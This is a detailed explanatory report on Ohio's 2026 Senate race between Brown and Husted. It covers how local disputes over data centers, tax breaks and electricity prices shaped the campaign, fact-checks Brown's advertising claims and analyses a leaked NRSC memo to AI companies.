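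On 6 April the council approved a summary of terms by five votes to one. Most of it wasn't binding, but one binding clause suspended the village's data center moratorium for this project. The council also declared the resolution an emergency, so it took effect at once and voters couldn't overturn it by referendum. An ordinary resolution takes effect after 30 days, which gives residents time to petition for a referendum.

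Residents petitioned anyway and collected 669 valid signatures, equal to almost half the votes cast in the village in the 2022 election for governor. They needed 35 percent of that vote total. The village's fiscal officer, April Grube, refused to certify the petition. She argued that the resolution was an emergency measure, and also that it was an administrative act, which Ohio's constitution exempts from referendums.

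The Supreme Court of Ohio ruled against Grube on 7 August in *State ex rel. McNamara-Smith v. Grube* (2026). State law requires a council to give its reasons for declaring an emergency. Ashville's council had cited public peace, health and safety, which repeated the statute, and the need to avoid unnecessary delay, which could justify almost any emergency. It hadn't explained why waiting 30 days would hurt the project. The court also held that Grube had no authority to decide whether the resolution was administrative, and left that question to the county board of elections. The ruling therefore didn't guarantee a vote, but the issue did reach the November ballot.

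Under the decision, a council could still use an emergency clause to avoid a referendum on a data center if the resolution gave a specific reason for urgency. But other villages now had a clear warning that a vague clause wouldn't protect a deal from voters.

### Google near Lima

Opponents of Google's data center in American Township, near Lima, had much less leverage because Google had arranged nearly everything before they knew it was the developer. Bistrozzi, a company Google had set up in Delaware in 2022, bought 373 acres of farmland for about $45 million. The county commissioners signed a three-year nondisclosure agreement in May 2025. The city of Lima agreed to sell the site 5 to 10 million gallons of water a day for 20 years. Google did not reveal itself as the developer until March 2026, according to Signal Ohio.

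By then, the county had agreed to exempt 75 percent of the data center's assessed value from property tax. In return, Bistrozzi promised the local schools $250,000 a year for 15 years, or $3.75 million in all.

Residents complained about construction noise and dust, and some reported that their wells had suddenly lost pressure or run dry. Google acknowledged in a flier that pumping groundwater out of a building site can affect wells this way, and asked affected residents to contact it. One neighbor, Charlene McCoy, blamed construction dust for skin inflammation so severe that she went to the hospital. Google declined to comment, and tests didn't establish where the irritant came from. Of 325 written comments to the state about the project's air permit, only two expressed support. Angry people are more likely to write, so the comments exaggerate the opposition, but a majority of nearby residents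 probably didn't support the project.

Google said it would spend $500 million in the area, including $50 million on roads, water systems and other public works. Molly Kocour Boyle, its regional head of public affairs, promised at least 1,000 construction jobs and about 50 well-paid permanent ones, and said the site would stay at or below 65 decibels, according to WLIO's *Google details $500M Lima data center, promises jobs and community investment*. She also cited an estimate, from an analysis of the industry rather than of Lima, that each job at a Google data center supports nearly nine others nearby. A rural township might well keep fewer of those jobs than a city would.

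The state granted the air permit in late May, allowing 115 gas-fired backup generators. The county port authority delayed some planned roundabouts after complaints, but construction continued, and none of the residents Signal Ohio interviewed thought they could stop it.

House Speaker Matt Huffman, who lives a few miles away, opposed the state tax break but avoided taking a position on Google's site. In 2022 he personally asked state regulators to reject a large solar farm in the same county because residents opposed it.

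### The Millersport hearing

On 17 August residents filled a school cafeteria in Millersport, east of Columbus, to object to a 1,350-megawatt gas plant. It would power a $2.1 billion data center that Vantage, a Denver company, was already building on 500 acres about a mile away. Signal Ohio reported that even the fiercest critics seemed to accept they couldn't stop the data center, so they focused on the plant.

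The plan called for 40 gas turbines and 132 diesel generators next to Buckeye Lake, a popular place for fishing and boating. Oil and Gas Watch, which tracks such projects, estimated that the plant would emit 6.6 million tons of carbon dioxide and 1,600 tons of other pollutants a year. Speakers talked mostly about local air quality, especially around schools and playgrounds. Some also resented that the state had waived half the sales tax on the project through 2035.

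Most of the supporters were union leaders, representing electricians, plumbers, carpenters, operating engineers and other trades. The developers expected the gas plant to need 6,600 construction workers over three years and the data center 2,500. Working close to home matters to people who often have to travel for big jobs. But the gas plant would permanently employ only about 20 people and the data center at least 50. Most of the union speakers came from Columbus or its suburbs, and residents groaned when people who wouldn't have to live beside the plant told them about the benefits.

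Matthew Santurello, a 25-year-old security supervisor at the data center, lived a few miles away. He told the hearing that people his age working in retail couldn't afford houses and that data center jobs paid better.

Dorsey Hager, head of the central Ohio building trades council, made a stronger argument for the plant itself. It would supply the data center directly, so the data center wouldn't compete with households for power from the grid. That should largely protect other customers from the rise in capacity prices, though the plant would still compete with other power stations for gas. Such a policy can help Ohio as a whole and still leave Millersport worse off, because the avoided cost is spread over millions of electricity customers in PJM's region while the added pollution falls most heavily on that small community.

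By August developers had sought permits for eight such private gas plants in Ohio since the start of 2025. A state agency, the Ohio Power Siting Board, decides whether to approve them, so a local moratorium can't block one. The board had until 26 November to rule on Millersport. *Ohio approves two large power plants exclusively for data centers* (Zuckerman, 2026) reported that state regulators approved two gas plants for data center campuses in central Ohio shortly before that deadline.

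### The Pike County campus

The largest project in the state, a 10-gigawatt data center planned near Piketon, had the least organized opposition. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing it on and around the site of a former uranium enrichment plant. Federal officials and SoftBank's chairman, Masayoshi Son, held a groundbreaking there on 20 March 2026.

On 17 August, the day of the Millersport hearing and the day before the NRSC's memo, OpenAI (2026) confirmed that it would be the tenant. It agreed to lease the campus for 20 years and use about 8 gigawatts for computing. Cooling and other overhead account for most of the rest of the power. Nvidia, which makes the AI chips, will supply the computing equipment and invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. The first 800 megawatts should open in 2028.

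SB Energy also plans up to 10 gigawatts of gas-fired power. Japan agreed to finance 9.2 gigawatts of it as part of a trade deal that lowered American tariffs on Japanese goods. The first 2 gigawatts should start running by the end of 2028.

OpenAI expects the project to create 35,000 construction jobs through 2032 and 2,500 permanent jobs. OpenAI and SB Energy each promised $40 million for local priorities, and SB Energy signed an agreement with the national building trades unions. The jobs and money would make a large difference in Pike County, one of the poorest counties in Ohio. Tony Montgomery, a county commissioner, called the project "a game changer". Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, also praised it.

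More than 100 people came to an open house in July, and Inside Climate News' *The Coming Out Party for the Country's Largest Gas Power Plant* reported no sign of an opposition campaign. Gina Doyle, who lives about three miles away and opposes the project, explained that almost everyone had worked at the uranium plant or was close to someone who had, and wanted to see the site in use again. Deborah Hopkins, who will be able to see the power plant from her front windows, had refused an offer for her house.

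OpenAI promised that SB Energy would pay for all the grid upgrades and transmission lines the data center needs, which would keep those costs off other people's bills. The effect on power prices is less certain. If the gas plants open on schedule, they should add roughly as much supply as the campus adds demand, but if the data center opens first, it will draw on a regional grid that is already short of capacity.

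Financing is another risk. Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion of OpenAI's lease and power payments, according to a Reuters report that ConstructConnect summarized. Nvidia is therefore investing in the landlord, guaranteeing the tenant and selling the chips. "They're basically all bankrolling each other," Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, told Inside Climate News. The arrangement may work for all of them if demand for AI keeps growing quickly, but otherwise the county could end up with large, specialized buildings and no tenant. Montgomery said the commissioners had raised this with the company and were still working on protections.

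The plans were still changing in November. SB Energy halved the project area in its permit application, partly because of concern about cultural sites (Forster, 2026, *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*). On 18 November the commissioners approved a non-binding term sheet that negotiators had finished at 1:30 that morning (Salley, 2026, *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*).

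### The Statehouse in 2026

In January 2026, two Republican state legislators introduced House Bill 646, which would have created a 13-member commission to study the effects of data centers on electricity, water, farmland and local economies. The commission would also have looked into reports that foreign propaganda was stirring up opposition to data centers. The House passed the bill unanimously in March.

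Events overtook it. In May legislative leaders set up a joint committee of both chambers instead, and on 1 June it heard four hours of often angry testimony. House Bill 646 then became a bill to regulate data centers. The new version would have:

- required the largest, those of 250 megawatts or more, to secure electricity to offset what they took from the grid;
- put data centers in their own class of electricity customers and barred utilities from charging their direct costs to anyone else;
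- required data centers to report their water use, and opened nondisclosure agreements to public records requests;
- cut the sales tax exemption to 50 percent and limited local property tax breaks.

The tax provision stopped the bill, at least for the summer. Some legislators, who had only recently learned what the exemption cost, wanted to abolish it and wouldn't vote to keep half of it. Huffman and other House leaders dropped the final vote late on the last night before a recess that ran until mid-November. Ohio therefore had no new state law on data centers when its residents voted for a senator, even though most legislators apparently wanted one.

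DeWine had acted on his own, pausing new awards of the sales tax exemption from 1 June, according to the law firm KJK's *Ohio Halts Data Center Tax Incentive Amid Growing Debate* (2026). Companies with existing agreements kept them. In WYSU's *Gov. DeWine says data centers are the 'future'* (2026), he said he wanted to "take a deep breath" and could bring the incentive back later. He still thought data centers would "be built somewhere" and that Ohio was better off having them, and he acknowledged that most of the jobs they create are indirect.

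Some evidence supports his view. A Brookings Institution study of 770 data centers in 93 counties found that private employment rose by 4 to 5 percent in the five or six years after a county got its first one. Researchers at Georgia Tech, however, found that the gains went mostly to metropolitan areas and were negligible in rural counties. Both findings could be right if cities account for most of the growth that Brookings measured. That would support DeWine's case for Ohio as a whole but weaken it for the farmland where developers increasingly wanted to build.

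### Opposition and support across party lines

In April a Bowling Green State University poll found that about three in five Ohioans had an unfavorable view of a data center in their hometown. Brown began attacking Husted over the issue three months later, so his advertising can't have created the hostility, though it may have increased it. A later Fox News poll found that 65 percent of Ohio voters opposed AI data centers, a share that would be hard to reach without many Republicans.

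The activists opposing data centers were just as politically mixed. An August meeting in Ashville drew interest from an environmental campaigner, a conservative "election integrity" advocate and an anti-vaccine lobbyist, according to Signal Ohio's *Data centers are animating Ohio politics* (2026). Marc Dann, a Democratic former attorney general, represented a group backing the Ashville residents in court. Data centers had support from Ohio's Republican governor and the Trump administration, and also from construction unions that have usually backed Democrats.

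Politicians adjusted quickly. In July Amy Acton, the Democratic candidate for governor, called for a moratorium on new data centers unless they met certain conditions (WYSU, *Democrat running for Ohio governor calls for conditional moratorium*, 2026). Her Republican opponent, Vivek Ramaswamy, repeatedly called the building boom "a good thing" in 2025, but by August 2026 he was holding a private town hall on the subject and promoting a plan that he said would give residents free electricity. Baram found that every candidate for governor now supported some kind of conditional halt.

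## Brown's advertising campaign and its claims

At the beginning of June 2026, Sherrod Brown had not yet made data centers a theme of his campaign. Volunteers across Ohio were gathering signatures for a ban on large ones, and he said he was unaware of the effort. He said that investors should pay for the data centers' electricity, not people in towns like Zanesville and Coshocton, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The data center backlash coming to key midterm battlegrounds*. This was a safe position because Husted and both candidates for governor were already saying something similar.

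Later that month Brown told Spectrum News, a cable news channel, that Ohio should eliminate its tax break for data centers. In July he began attacking Husted over the issue. Signal Ohio reported that he and other Democrats had been reluctant to do so because construction unions support data centers.

The timing made sense because Ohioans had learned in May that the tax break cost $1.6 billion in 2025, and the legislature had left for the summer in June without passing a law on data centers. The race was also very close. In WOSU's *Ad targets Husted on data center support* (2026), a panel discussion recorded on 15 July, the host said Brown led by less than a point in an average of recent polls and asked whether that was why Brown had become more aggressive. Brian Rothenberg, a Democratic strategist, replied that the polls hadn't moved even though Republicans had spent heavily against Brown.

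### The advertisements

Brown's first television ad about data centers began running in the week of 6 July (Cama, 2026, *Data centers heat up Ohio Senate race*). It presents Husted as "the face of data centers in Ohio". The narrator accuses him of recruiting data centers aggressively, "cutting sweetheart tax deals" and fast-tracking approvals while residents' electricity bills soared. The ad ends with the question of who Husted is really working for. Signal Ohio noted that Brown didn't use the ad to explain what he would do differently.

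*Sherrod Brown aims to court anti-data center voters* (Parks, 2026) reported that Brown had released two more ads by 20 July. According to Sivaraman, two of the three July ads attacked Husted's support for the tax breaks, and one promised to make data centers pay the full cost of their electricity. Brown had therefore added a policy to the attack within two weeks.

The wording of Brown's ads got harsher. WCPO's *Leaked memo about data centers shows GOP worried* quotes one that called Husted "a chief reason Ohio has so many of those centers" and said he had "force-fed" them to the state. Other advertising for Brown accused Husted of giving corporations over $2.5 billion in tax breaks and making electric bills "spike by thousands of dollars", according to MPR News' *Voters are fed up with data centers*. On social media, Brown claimed that the $2.5 billion had led companies to fill Ohio with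 226 data centers (WVXU's *Republicans worry data centers will cost Jon Husted his Senate seat*).

A September ad showed Google's data center in Lancaster, southeast of Columbus. The account of the ad comes from *Democrat’s Data Center Attack Backfires as Google Money Trail Surfaces*, a partisan website's article that SeekAndFind (2026) reposted on a conservative forum. In the article, a Republican strategist objected that Google's political action committee had given Brown $20,000 over his career. The donations are embarrassing, but they are tiny beside the $68 million he raised for this race.

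By October data centers were part of Brown's standard speech. Davis-Diver (2026) reported in *In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* that Brown told supporters in Toledo, about 20 miles from a data center Meta was building, that the "crypto/data center crowd" had promised to spend $30 million against him. Brown meant Fairshake, a super PAC backed by cryptocurrency companies and investors, which had spent over $55 million by late October. Fairshake's dispute with Senate Democrats was over a cryptocurrency bill, so Brown overstated the connection when he described its money as coming from data centers too.

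### What the ads cost

AdImpact, a firm that tracks political advertising, estimated that Brown's campaign had spent $2.4 million on data center ads by early September, according to MediaPost's *Midterm Spending Surges For Ads Targeting Candidates Supporting Data Centers*. That figure excludes spending by super PACs and other groups that supported him.

Campaigns and outside groups spent about $5.3 million on ads mentioning data centers in all of the year's Senate races from January to August, according to an NPR analysis of AdImpact data published by MPR News. Subtracting Brown's $2.4 million leaves about $2.9 million for his allies in Ohio and for everyone else in every other state, which sets a rough upper limit on his allies' spending. The limit is rough because MediaPost and NPR evidently count different things. MediaPost gives a national total of $7.6 million across all races, and NPR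 gives more than $45 million.

Either way, these were small sums in a race with over $500 million of advertising. Mike Gonidakis, a Republican strategist on the WOSU panel, estimated that one 30-second spot during a popular football game could cost up to $80,000. At that price, $2.4 million would buy 30 spots. Summer airtime is cheaper, and Brown also spread his message through interviews and news coverage of the ads. But at least until September, data centers made up a much smaller share of the race's advertising spending than the attention they received would suggest.

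### The building trades

The ads put Brown at odds with some of his traditional supporters. Consultants for the Ohio Chamber of Commerce counted about 19,400 temporary construction jobs at data centers in 2024, many of which go to union members. Matt Szollosi, who leads ACT Ohio, the building trades' political umbrella group, defended the tax break that Brown wanted to end, telling legislators in June that Ohio would lose projects if it became less competitive with other states. When Signal Ohio asked Brown about the issue, he repeated his attacks on Husted and didn't address the unions' arguments.

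ACT Ohio was neutral in the Senate race as of July, although it had endorsed the Republican Vivek Ramaswamy for governor. The Ohio Building Trades, which represents nearly 100,000 workers, endorsed Sherrod Brown's previous campaign in March 2024, according to that campaign's *ICYMI* (2024). Sivaraman wrote in 2026 that the state building trades council had endorsed Brown "in March". This may refer to the 2024 endorsement, since a 2026 endorsement would be hard to reconcile with Signal Ohio's report that the statewide group was neutral.

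Several construction unions switched from Brown to Husted in 2025, at least eight months before Brown's first ad, so the ads can't have caused those switches. Local 18 of the operating engineers, which covers most of Ohio, and the building trades council for northwest Ohio switched in September, and Local 66 followed in October (Axios' *Scoop* (2025)). The boilermakers also switched, praising Husted's support for skilled trades and domestic energy production (Washington Examiner's *Sherrod Brown loses fourth union endorsement to Republican Jon Husted*). The Cleveland building trades council, which Jon Husted for Senate describes as 29 unions with more than 10,000 members, endorsed him too.

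Other unions stayed with Brown. The national electrical workers' union endorsed him, as did six of its locals with 21,000 members in Ohio, according to WCPO's *Ohio labor unions, traditional allies of Democrats, have drifted right*. The steelworkers backed him for his record on trade and pensions (*United Steelworkers endorses Sherrod Brown in Ohio U.S. Senate race*). The Ohio AFL-CIO, the state's main federation of unions, also supported him. Its president, Tim Burga, defended data centers as a source of good union jobs.

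The most telling endorsement came from the Columbus/Central Ohio Building and Construction Trades Council, whose members get a large share of their work from data centers. Most of the state's data centers are in the council's region. Its *C/COBCTC 2026 General Election Endorsements* (2026), dated 24 July, lists Brown, though all three of his July ads were already out. The council may have chosen him earlier, but it didn't withdraw its support.

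David Niven, the University of Cincinnati political scientist, thought Brown was right to take the risk. Niven, who once wrote speeches for a Democratic governor, acknowledged that opposing a union is still "a bitter pill" for a Democrat. But he told Signal Ohio that concern about data centers crossed party lines, while many Ohio unions had proved unreliable allies and "not terribly influential" with voters. Brown lost in 2024 even though the statewide building trades had backed him, which supports Niven's last point.

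Not all union members agreed with their leaders. Andrew Gula, who collected signatures for the proposed ban, told Sivaraman that some people who worked on AI data centers felt they were helping to automate other people's jobs.

### What Brown proposed

Brown wanted to end the tax break, make data centers pay for their own power and let communities decide whether to accept them. He also said companies should limit their water use and recirculate the water. At a stop in Ironton on 11 July, he called for "a local decision with everyone knowing what is at stake".

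These were modest proposals. Ending the tax break would stop new awards, but Amazon, Meta and Google have contracts that last until the 2050s. Lydia Mihalik, the state's development director, suggested that Ohio could try to renegotiate them but conceded that the companies would do what was best for their business (WYSU). Experts told Sivaraman that state commissions and the regional power market have most of the power to lower electricity bills, and that federal legislation would do little. That is a problem for both Brown's promise and the bill Husted introduced the day after Brown's first ad came out. Husted also called data centers a local decision, so the candidates' stated policies were closer than the ads implied.

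Brown didn't propose halting construction statewide, even though 71 percent of Ohioans in a Bowling Green State University poll favored a temporary ban. Amy Acton, his party's candidate for governor, had proposed a conditional moratorium, but Brown didn't respond when Sivaraman asked him about it.

Austin Baurichter, one of the lawyers behind the proposed ban, compared both candidates' promises to handing an umbrella to someone drowning in a flood. He wanted a full 12-month moratorium, and estimated that about 65 percent of his group's members were conservatives or had voted for Trump. Chris Gibbs, who chairs the Ohio Democratic Party's rural caucus, thought it would be shortsighted for Democrats to oppose data centers outright and preferred to help communities negotiate better deals. Brown's position was closer to Gibbs's. It let him attack Husted for Ohio's existing data centers without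 telling construction workers that he would block new ones.

### Was Husted "a chief reason"?

WCPO judged Brown's ads accurate in saying that Husted helped bring data centers to Ohio. He promoted them for six years as lieutenant governor. In December 2024, a month before he left for the Senate, he and other officials announced a $10 billion expansion by Amazon (JobsOhio's *Governor DeWine Announces $10 Billion Investment Plan from Amazon Web Services* (2024)).

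Calling Husted "a chief reason" for the number of data centers in Ohio goes further than the evidence. *Ohio's biggest data centers secured decades of tax breaks* (2026) reports that Amazon, Meta and Google signed their agreements between 2014 and 2018, when John Kasich was governor. Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, also attributed the deal to Kasich (States Newsroom's *Ohio US Senator calls to end data center subsidies* (2026)). Moreno had a political interest in shifting blame from Husted, but the dates support his account. Companies also had other reasons to choose Ohio; Mihalik cited the state's costs, energy supply and location.

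The evidence for "fast-tracking" and "force-fed" is weaker still. No single state office approves a data center, and the first ad's narrator doesn't name an approval that Husted sped up. Some local officials sought data centers and offered them property tax breaks. Residents often had little say, but in many places county and city governments were at least as responsible for that as Husted. It would have been accurate to call Husted one of the industry's leading promoters in Ohio.

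Husted's spokeswoman, Amy Natoce, accused Brown of hypocrisy. The Republican Party publicized Brown's 2015 praise for Amazon's data center in a post by Lovell (2026). Gonidakis said that Brown had been in the Senate throughout the boom and objected only a few months before an election. These are fair criticisms of Brown, but they don't make Husted less responsible. Natoce also argued that local leaders should decide what is right for their residents, which doesn't explain why Husted had supported a statewide tax break.

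### The $2.5 billion in tax breaks

Brown's figure matches one in the Ohio Chamber of Commerce's report on the industry. Signal Ohio's *Data centers have claimed $2.5 billion in tax breaks since 2017* describes that figure as the combined total of the state sales tax exemption, state job creation credits and local property tax breaks from 2017 to 2024.

The amount is therefore well founded, but Husted was not responsible for all of it. Local governments granted the property tax breaks, and the total includes two years before he became lieutenant governor. Those two years probably account for little of the total, since the sales tax exemption was still cheap then, but much of the later cost came from the Kasich-era agreements.

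In an August interview, Brown said that Husted had "pushed the legislature" to provide the $2.5 billion (WYSU). This version is less accurate because the legislature had created and expanded the exemption before Husted became lieutenant governor, and it voted in 2025 to stop new awards.

Brown also left out the taxes that data centers generated, which the chamber's report estimated at about $5.2 billion over the same eight years, roughly twice what they received in tax breaks. But his figure omits 2025, when companies avoided about $2 billion more in state and local sales taxes, so an up-to-date total for the tax breaks would have been far higher.

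Husted told Spectrum News that he had always tried to hold the companies accountable by making them pay local property taxes, according to MPR News. But local governments usually waive 75 percent of a data center's property tax for 15 to 30 years, according to Signal Ohio. By the time he spoke to Spectrum News, Husted had also come out against new awards of the sales tax exemption.

### "226 data centers"

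The figure of 226 is within the range of published counts. Republicans didn't contest it, and the article that Lovell circulated to embarrass Brown also used it.

Brown's claim that Husted's tax breaks brought all 226 data centers to Ohio is flawed. Some opened before Husted became lieutenant governor, and others are small facilities that would struggle to meet the exemption's $100 million investment requirement. Brown also combined figures from different dates. The report that apparently gave him the $2.5 billion figure counted only 179 data centers, and none of the tax breaks granted through 2024 can have been for data centers that opened in 2026.

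### House Bill 6 and the $663 claim

On 1 July, shortly before the first data center ad, Brown blamed higher electricity bills on House Bill 6, a law that Husted had backed, rather than on data centers. He wrote on X that Ohioans' rates had risen by $663 a year since the law passed. Democrats had been campaigning against the law for years, mostly without success, according to Signal Ohio.

House Bill 6 was a 2019 state law that bailed out FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility company, at a cost of $1.3 billion. Abernethy, who checked Brown's claim for the fact-checking site PolitiFact, describes its four parts:

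- a monthly surcharge on nearly all customers to support two nuclear plants, which would have raised about $150 million a year;
- a guarantee of revenue for the utility, however much power its customers used;
- subsidies for coal plants, which cost each household $1.30 to $1.50 a month;
- weaker requirements for utilities to save energy and buy renewable power.

FirstEnergy spent $60 million on bribes to get the law passed, in what many regard as the largest corruption case in Ohio's history. Prosecutors charged eight people but not Husted, who testified in March 2026 that he had known nothing about the bribery. But he had championed the bill as lieutenant governor. FirstEnergy executives called him their "golden boy" in messages that became trial evidence, and they described how hard he worked to win over DeWine and legislators. Groups funded by FirstEnergy had also heavily supported the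 DeWine–Husted campaign in 2018. WinSenate, an outside group supporting Brown, brought the scandal into the Senate race with an ad about a secret $1 million payment to help Husted's campaign (Semblen's *Ohio Senate 2026 ads*).

Abernethy rated Brown's claim "Half True" on 20 July. Husted had supported the law, and the average annual bill had risen by $663 between October 2019 and January 2026, but the law caused very little of that increase. Legislators repealed the revenue guarantee and the nuclear surcharge in 2021, before FirstEnergy had collected any of the surcharge. The coal subsidies cost a household at most $18 a year, less than 3 percent of the increase. They ended in May 2025, so they shouldn't have been part of the January 2026 bill.

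Brown's campaign cited an estimate by the consulting firm Runnerstone that Ohioans had paid $527 million in subsidies under the law. That is about $100 for each of roughly five million households over the whole period.

Noah Dormady, an energy policy expert at Ohio State University who was an expert witness in the House Bill 6 trial, called it "irresponsible" to blame the law for the whole increase. He pointed to data centers' demand for power, the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and the retail auctions in which Ohio utilities buy power for their customers. He said the utilities restrict supply in those auctions, which pushes up prices. Natural gas was also unusually expensive because the Strait of Hormuz had closed, and PJM had been giving priority to gas plants.

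Natoce replied that it was "quite literally impossible" for House Bill 6 to be raising rates, because the state had repealed its subsidies. She was mostly right about the bills people were paying in 2026. But customers had paid the coal charge for years, and the law's weaker rules on energy saving and renewable power remained in force, so it could still be having some effect.

The fact-check hurt Brown's argument about House Bill 6 but helped his argument about data centers, which the experts considered a more important cause. Brown had already switched his television ads to the data center argument by the time Abernethy published the fact-check.

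### Electric bills up "by thousands of dollars"

The average bill in Ohio rose by more than 53 percent between June 2021 and June 2026, far more than the national average, according to data that Sivaraman cites. In June 2026 the average household paid $155.65 a month, or about $1,868 a year.

Those figures rule out an increase of thousands of dollars a year, because the whole annual bill was less than $2,000. The claim could be true only if it adds up the extra amounts paid over several years. If the annual bill had risen steadily by a total of $663 between October 2019 and January 2026, an average household would have paid about $2,000 more over those six years than if its bill had stayed the same. That amount includes increases from all causes, including inflation and fuel prices.

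Data centers account for only part of the increase. Even the whole jump in capacity prices in June 2025, which had other causes too, came to only about $176 a year for a typical household. These figures don't suggest that data centers had cost an average household thousands of dollars. Brown would have been justified in saying that data centers were helping to push up bills and would probably push them up further.

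Husted's campaign responded by citing his work with Trump on making data center companies cover their own power costs. AI companies pledged to pay for their own power at a White House event in March 2026, after the increase Brown complained about.

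## The memo of 18 August 2026 and the response to it

The NRSC dated its memo 18 August, six weeks after Brown's first data center ad. The one-page memo, headed "Ohio Data Center Risk", was addressed to AI companies. Isenstadt reported on the memo for Axios early the next morning and included a copy. ABC News, NPR and Signal Ohio's statewide newsroom, Signal Statewide, also obtained it.

The memo's leaker and the companies that received it remain unknown. Isenstadt described the recipients as top AI companies. ABC News' *Backlash to data centers could cost GOP a Senate seat in Ohio* (2026) narrowed this to AI companies operating in the state. These could include OpenAI, Nvidia and Meta, which all had projects there, but none of the reporters who obtained the memo named a recipient.

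### The committee's argument

The committee began by calling the race a "dead heat", a description that ABC News traced to the committee's private polling. Two recent Fox News polls had Brown ahead by eight points. The committee then wrote that "the new ingredient (and the new problem) is data centers", as quoted in *How Will Data Centers Affect Ohio's Elections?* (Downs, 2026). It said Brown had made data centers the centerpiece of his campaign and his "de facto opponent", and was "using it because it works". It called data centers, more than anything else in the race, "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

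The committee argued that campaigns and party committees couldn't repair the "toxic brand" of a whole industry. It said the companies that wanted to build data centers had to show Ohioans "who benefits, who pays, and why a community should want one", and that the issue would continue to dominate the race until they did.

The committee ended the memo by warning that if Husted lost and data centers got the blame, politicians across the country would notice, "and they will not go near the next one". It predicted that the campaign against data centers would spread far beyond Ohio. According to Signal Ohio, the committee wrote in the closing lines that "the industry will be blamed" and that elected officials would learn "a cautionary lesson".

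### How strong the evidence was

The committee's claims about Brown's advertising hold up. It counted three television ads and said Brown had spent millions on more than 6,000 "points". Gizmodo's *Republicans Turn to Elon Musk and AI Super PACs for a Bailout* quotes the passage containing the points figure. One point is an audience equal to 1 percent of the viewers in a market. If Brown bought 6,000 points across the state, the average viewer saw one of the ads about 60 times, or roughly ten times a week since early July. AdImpact's estimate of $2.4 million by early September is low for "millions" but consistent with it.

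Its evidence that the ads were working is weaker. The committee cited polling that found the data center attack "significantly more effective" than traditional messages, and said this was because the attack gave voters new information. Campaign pollsters usually test a message by reading it to people and asking whether it changes how they would vote. People often react strongly to something they hear for the first time, but the effect can fade with repetition. The committee hasn't released the poll's questions or numbers.

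"Dead heat" and "it works" are also in tension. Polls in mid-July had already shown a near tie, so if the race was still tied on 18 August, six weeks of heavy advertising had hardly moved it. The ads may have worked by keeping Husted from pulling ahead with all the outside money behind him. But someone who trusts the committee's polling can't also treat it as evidence of a collapse caused by data centers.

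The claim that data centers were hurting Husted more than anything else goes further than the polling result, which compares one line of attack with others but not with Trump's unpopularity, which didn't depend on advertising. Gizmodo reported that Reuters had recently put Trump's approval at 33 percent, his lowest ever. None of the widely quoted passages of the memo mentions him.

Ground News' *Leaked GOP memo*, a summary of press coverage, adds that the committee cited 7 in 10 Americans as opposing AI data centers. The figure appears to come from a March Gallup poll, in which 71 percent opposed building one in their own area. Someone can object to a data center nearby without wanting fewer of them in the country, so that wording slightly overstates the finding. The distinction may not have mattered much for a candidate in Ohio, where dozens of communities had a project nearby or feared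 one.

The forecasts about other states had a different weakness. Politicians there were already turning against data centers before Ohio voted. On the date of the memo, Pennsylvania's Democratic governor, Josh Shapiro, who had courted data centers for years, signed an executive order restricting them. The same day, Chuck Gray won a Republican House primary in Wyoming after running ads that promised to "stop data centers", according to Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election*. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, had imposed a statewide moratorium on the largest new data centers in July. A defeat for Husted might speed up this retreat, but it would probably continue even if he won.

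### What the committee asked for

The committee asked the companies to improve how Ohioans saw data centers, but not to give up their tax breaks, build fewer data centers or publish their agreements with local officials.

The memo did, however, describe a policy that it said Republicans could win with. It claimed that Americans preferred, by "overwhelming margins", a Republican who would allow data centers only where residents had approved them in a local vote, and only if the centers paid for their own power, water and other utilities. The comparison was with a Democrat who wanted to stop construction altogether and so "cause America to lose the AI race to China".

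That comparison is loaded, and it didn't describe the Ohio race. Brown wanted decisions made locally and data centers to pay for their own power, but he didn't want to halt construction, so he was closer to the Republican in the question than to the Democrat. The result is also hard to reconcile with the Bowling Green State University poll in which 71 percent of Ohioans favored a temporary ban, though mentioning China in a poll question changes the answers.

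Requiring local votes would have been a large change in Ohio. Eleven days before the memo, residents of Ashville had needed a state Supreme Court ruling just to keep their chance of voting on one project. If the companies had accepted such a rule, they might have lost many of their sites. But the committee offered the rule as a position for candidates, and its request to the companies was about persuasion.

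Many of the complaints were accurate, so it was a mistake to treat this as a problem of perception. The state's tax break was costly, and data centers were helping to raise the price of power. A truthful explanation of "who pays" would have had to include Ohio taxpayers and other electricity customers. The companies could have changed that answer by paying more, which would also have given them something better to advertise.

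Bernie Moreno, Ohio's other Republican senator, expressed a similar view at an energy conference in Columbus in early September. He blamed the industry and government officials for "the worst sales pitch in the history of sales pitches", but he called for a change of policy. States Newsroom reported that he wanted companies to stop accepting tax breaks. If they didn't, he said, he would probably introduce a federal bill to tax any such break at 100 percent, making it worthless. Husted's office didn't respond when asked whether he agreed.

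### Why the committee may have written it

The committee may have believed what it wrote. It had private polling, and admitting in writing that its own candidate was in trouble was risky. People in the industry were just as worried. Isenstadt reported that internal polls seen by AI executives and leading Republicans showed data centers were about as popular as spent nuclear waste. In public polling, the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found that the share of people opposing new data centers in their area rose by 12 percentage points between late winter and summer.

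Most commentators read the memo as a request for money. A New York Times article, republished in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The data center backlash bursts into the midterms*, called it "a desperate plea" for the industry to pay for an advertising campaign. Katie Harbath, a former NRSC employee, described it as a "bat signal" to outside groups and wrote that she had never seen anything like it. The committee also urged data center developers to spend money, according to the Washington Examiner's *GOP gives candidates room to break on data centers* (2026).

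The phrase "dead heat" fits this reading well. Donors are reluctant to spend on a candidate who is eight points behind or comfortably ahead, so the most useful thing to tell them is that the race is tied. There was also a lot of money to raise. Gizmodo cited a Reuters count of $517 million in corporate spending on the midterms, a record, and a *Wired* report that Elon Musk planned to spend about $200 million.

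A Republican operative made the same accusation, telling Axios that Republican groups had been raising money from tech companies for months while holding back funds that could have helped candidates answer the attacks. "Maybe they should stop trying to shake down these tech companies," the operative said, referring to the NRSC. The operative spoke anonymously and may have had a grudge or a rival group to promote. But MPR News reported that Husted wasn't airing any ads about data centers, so the committee was asking companies to make a case that its own candidate wasn't making on television.

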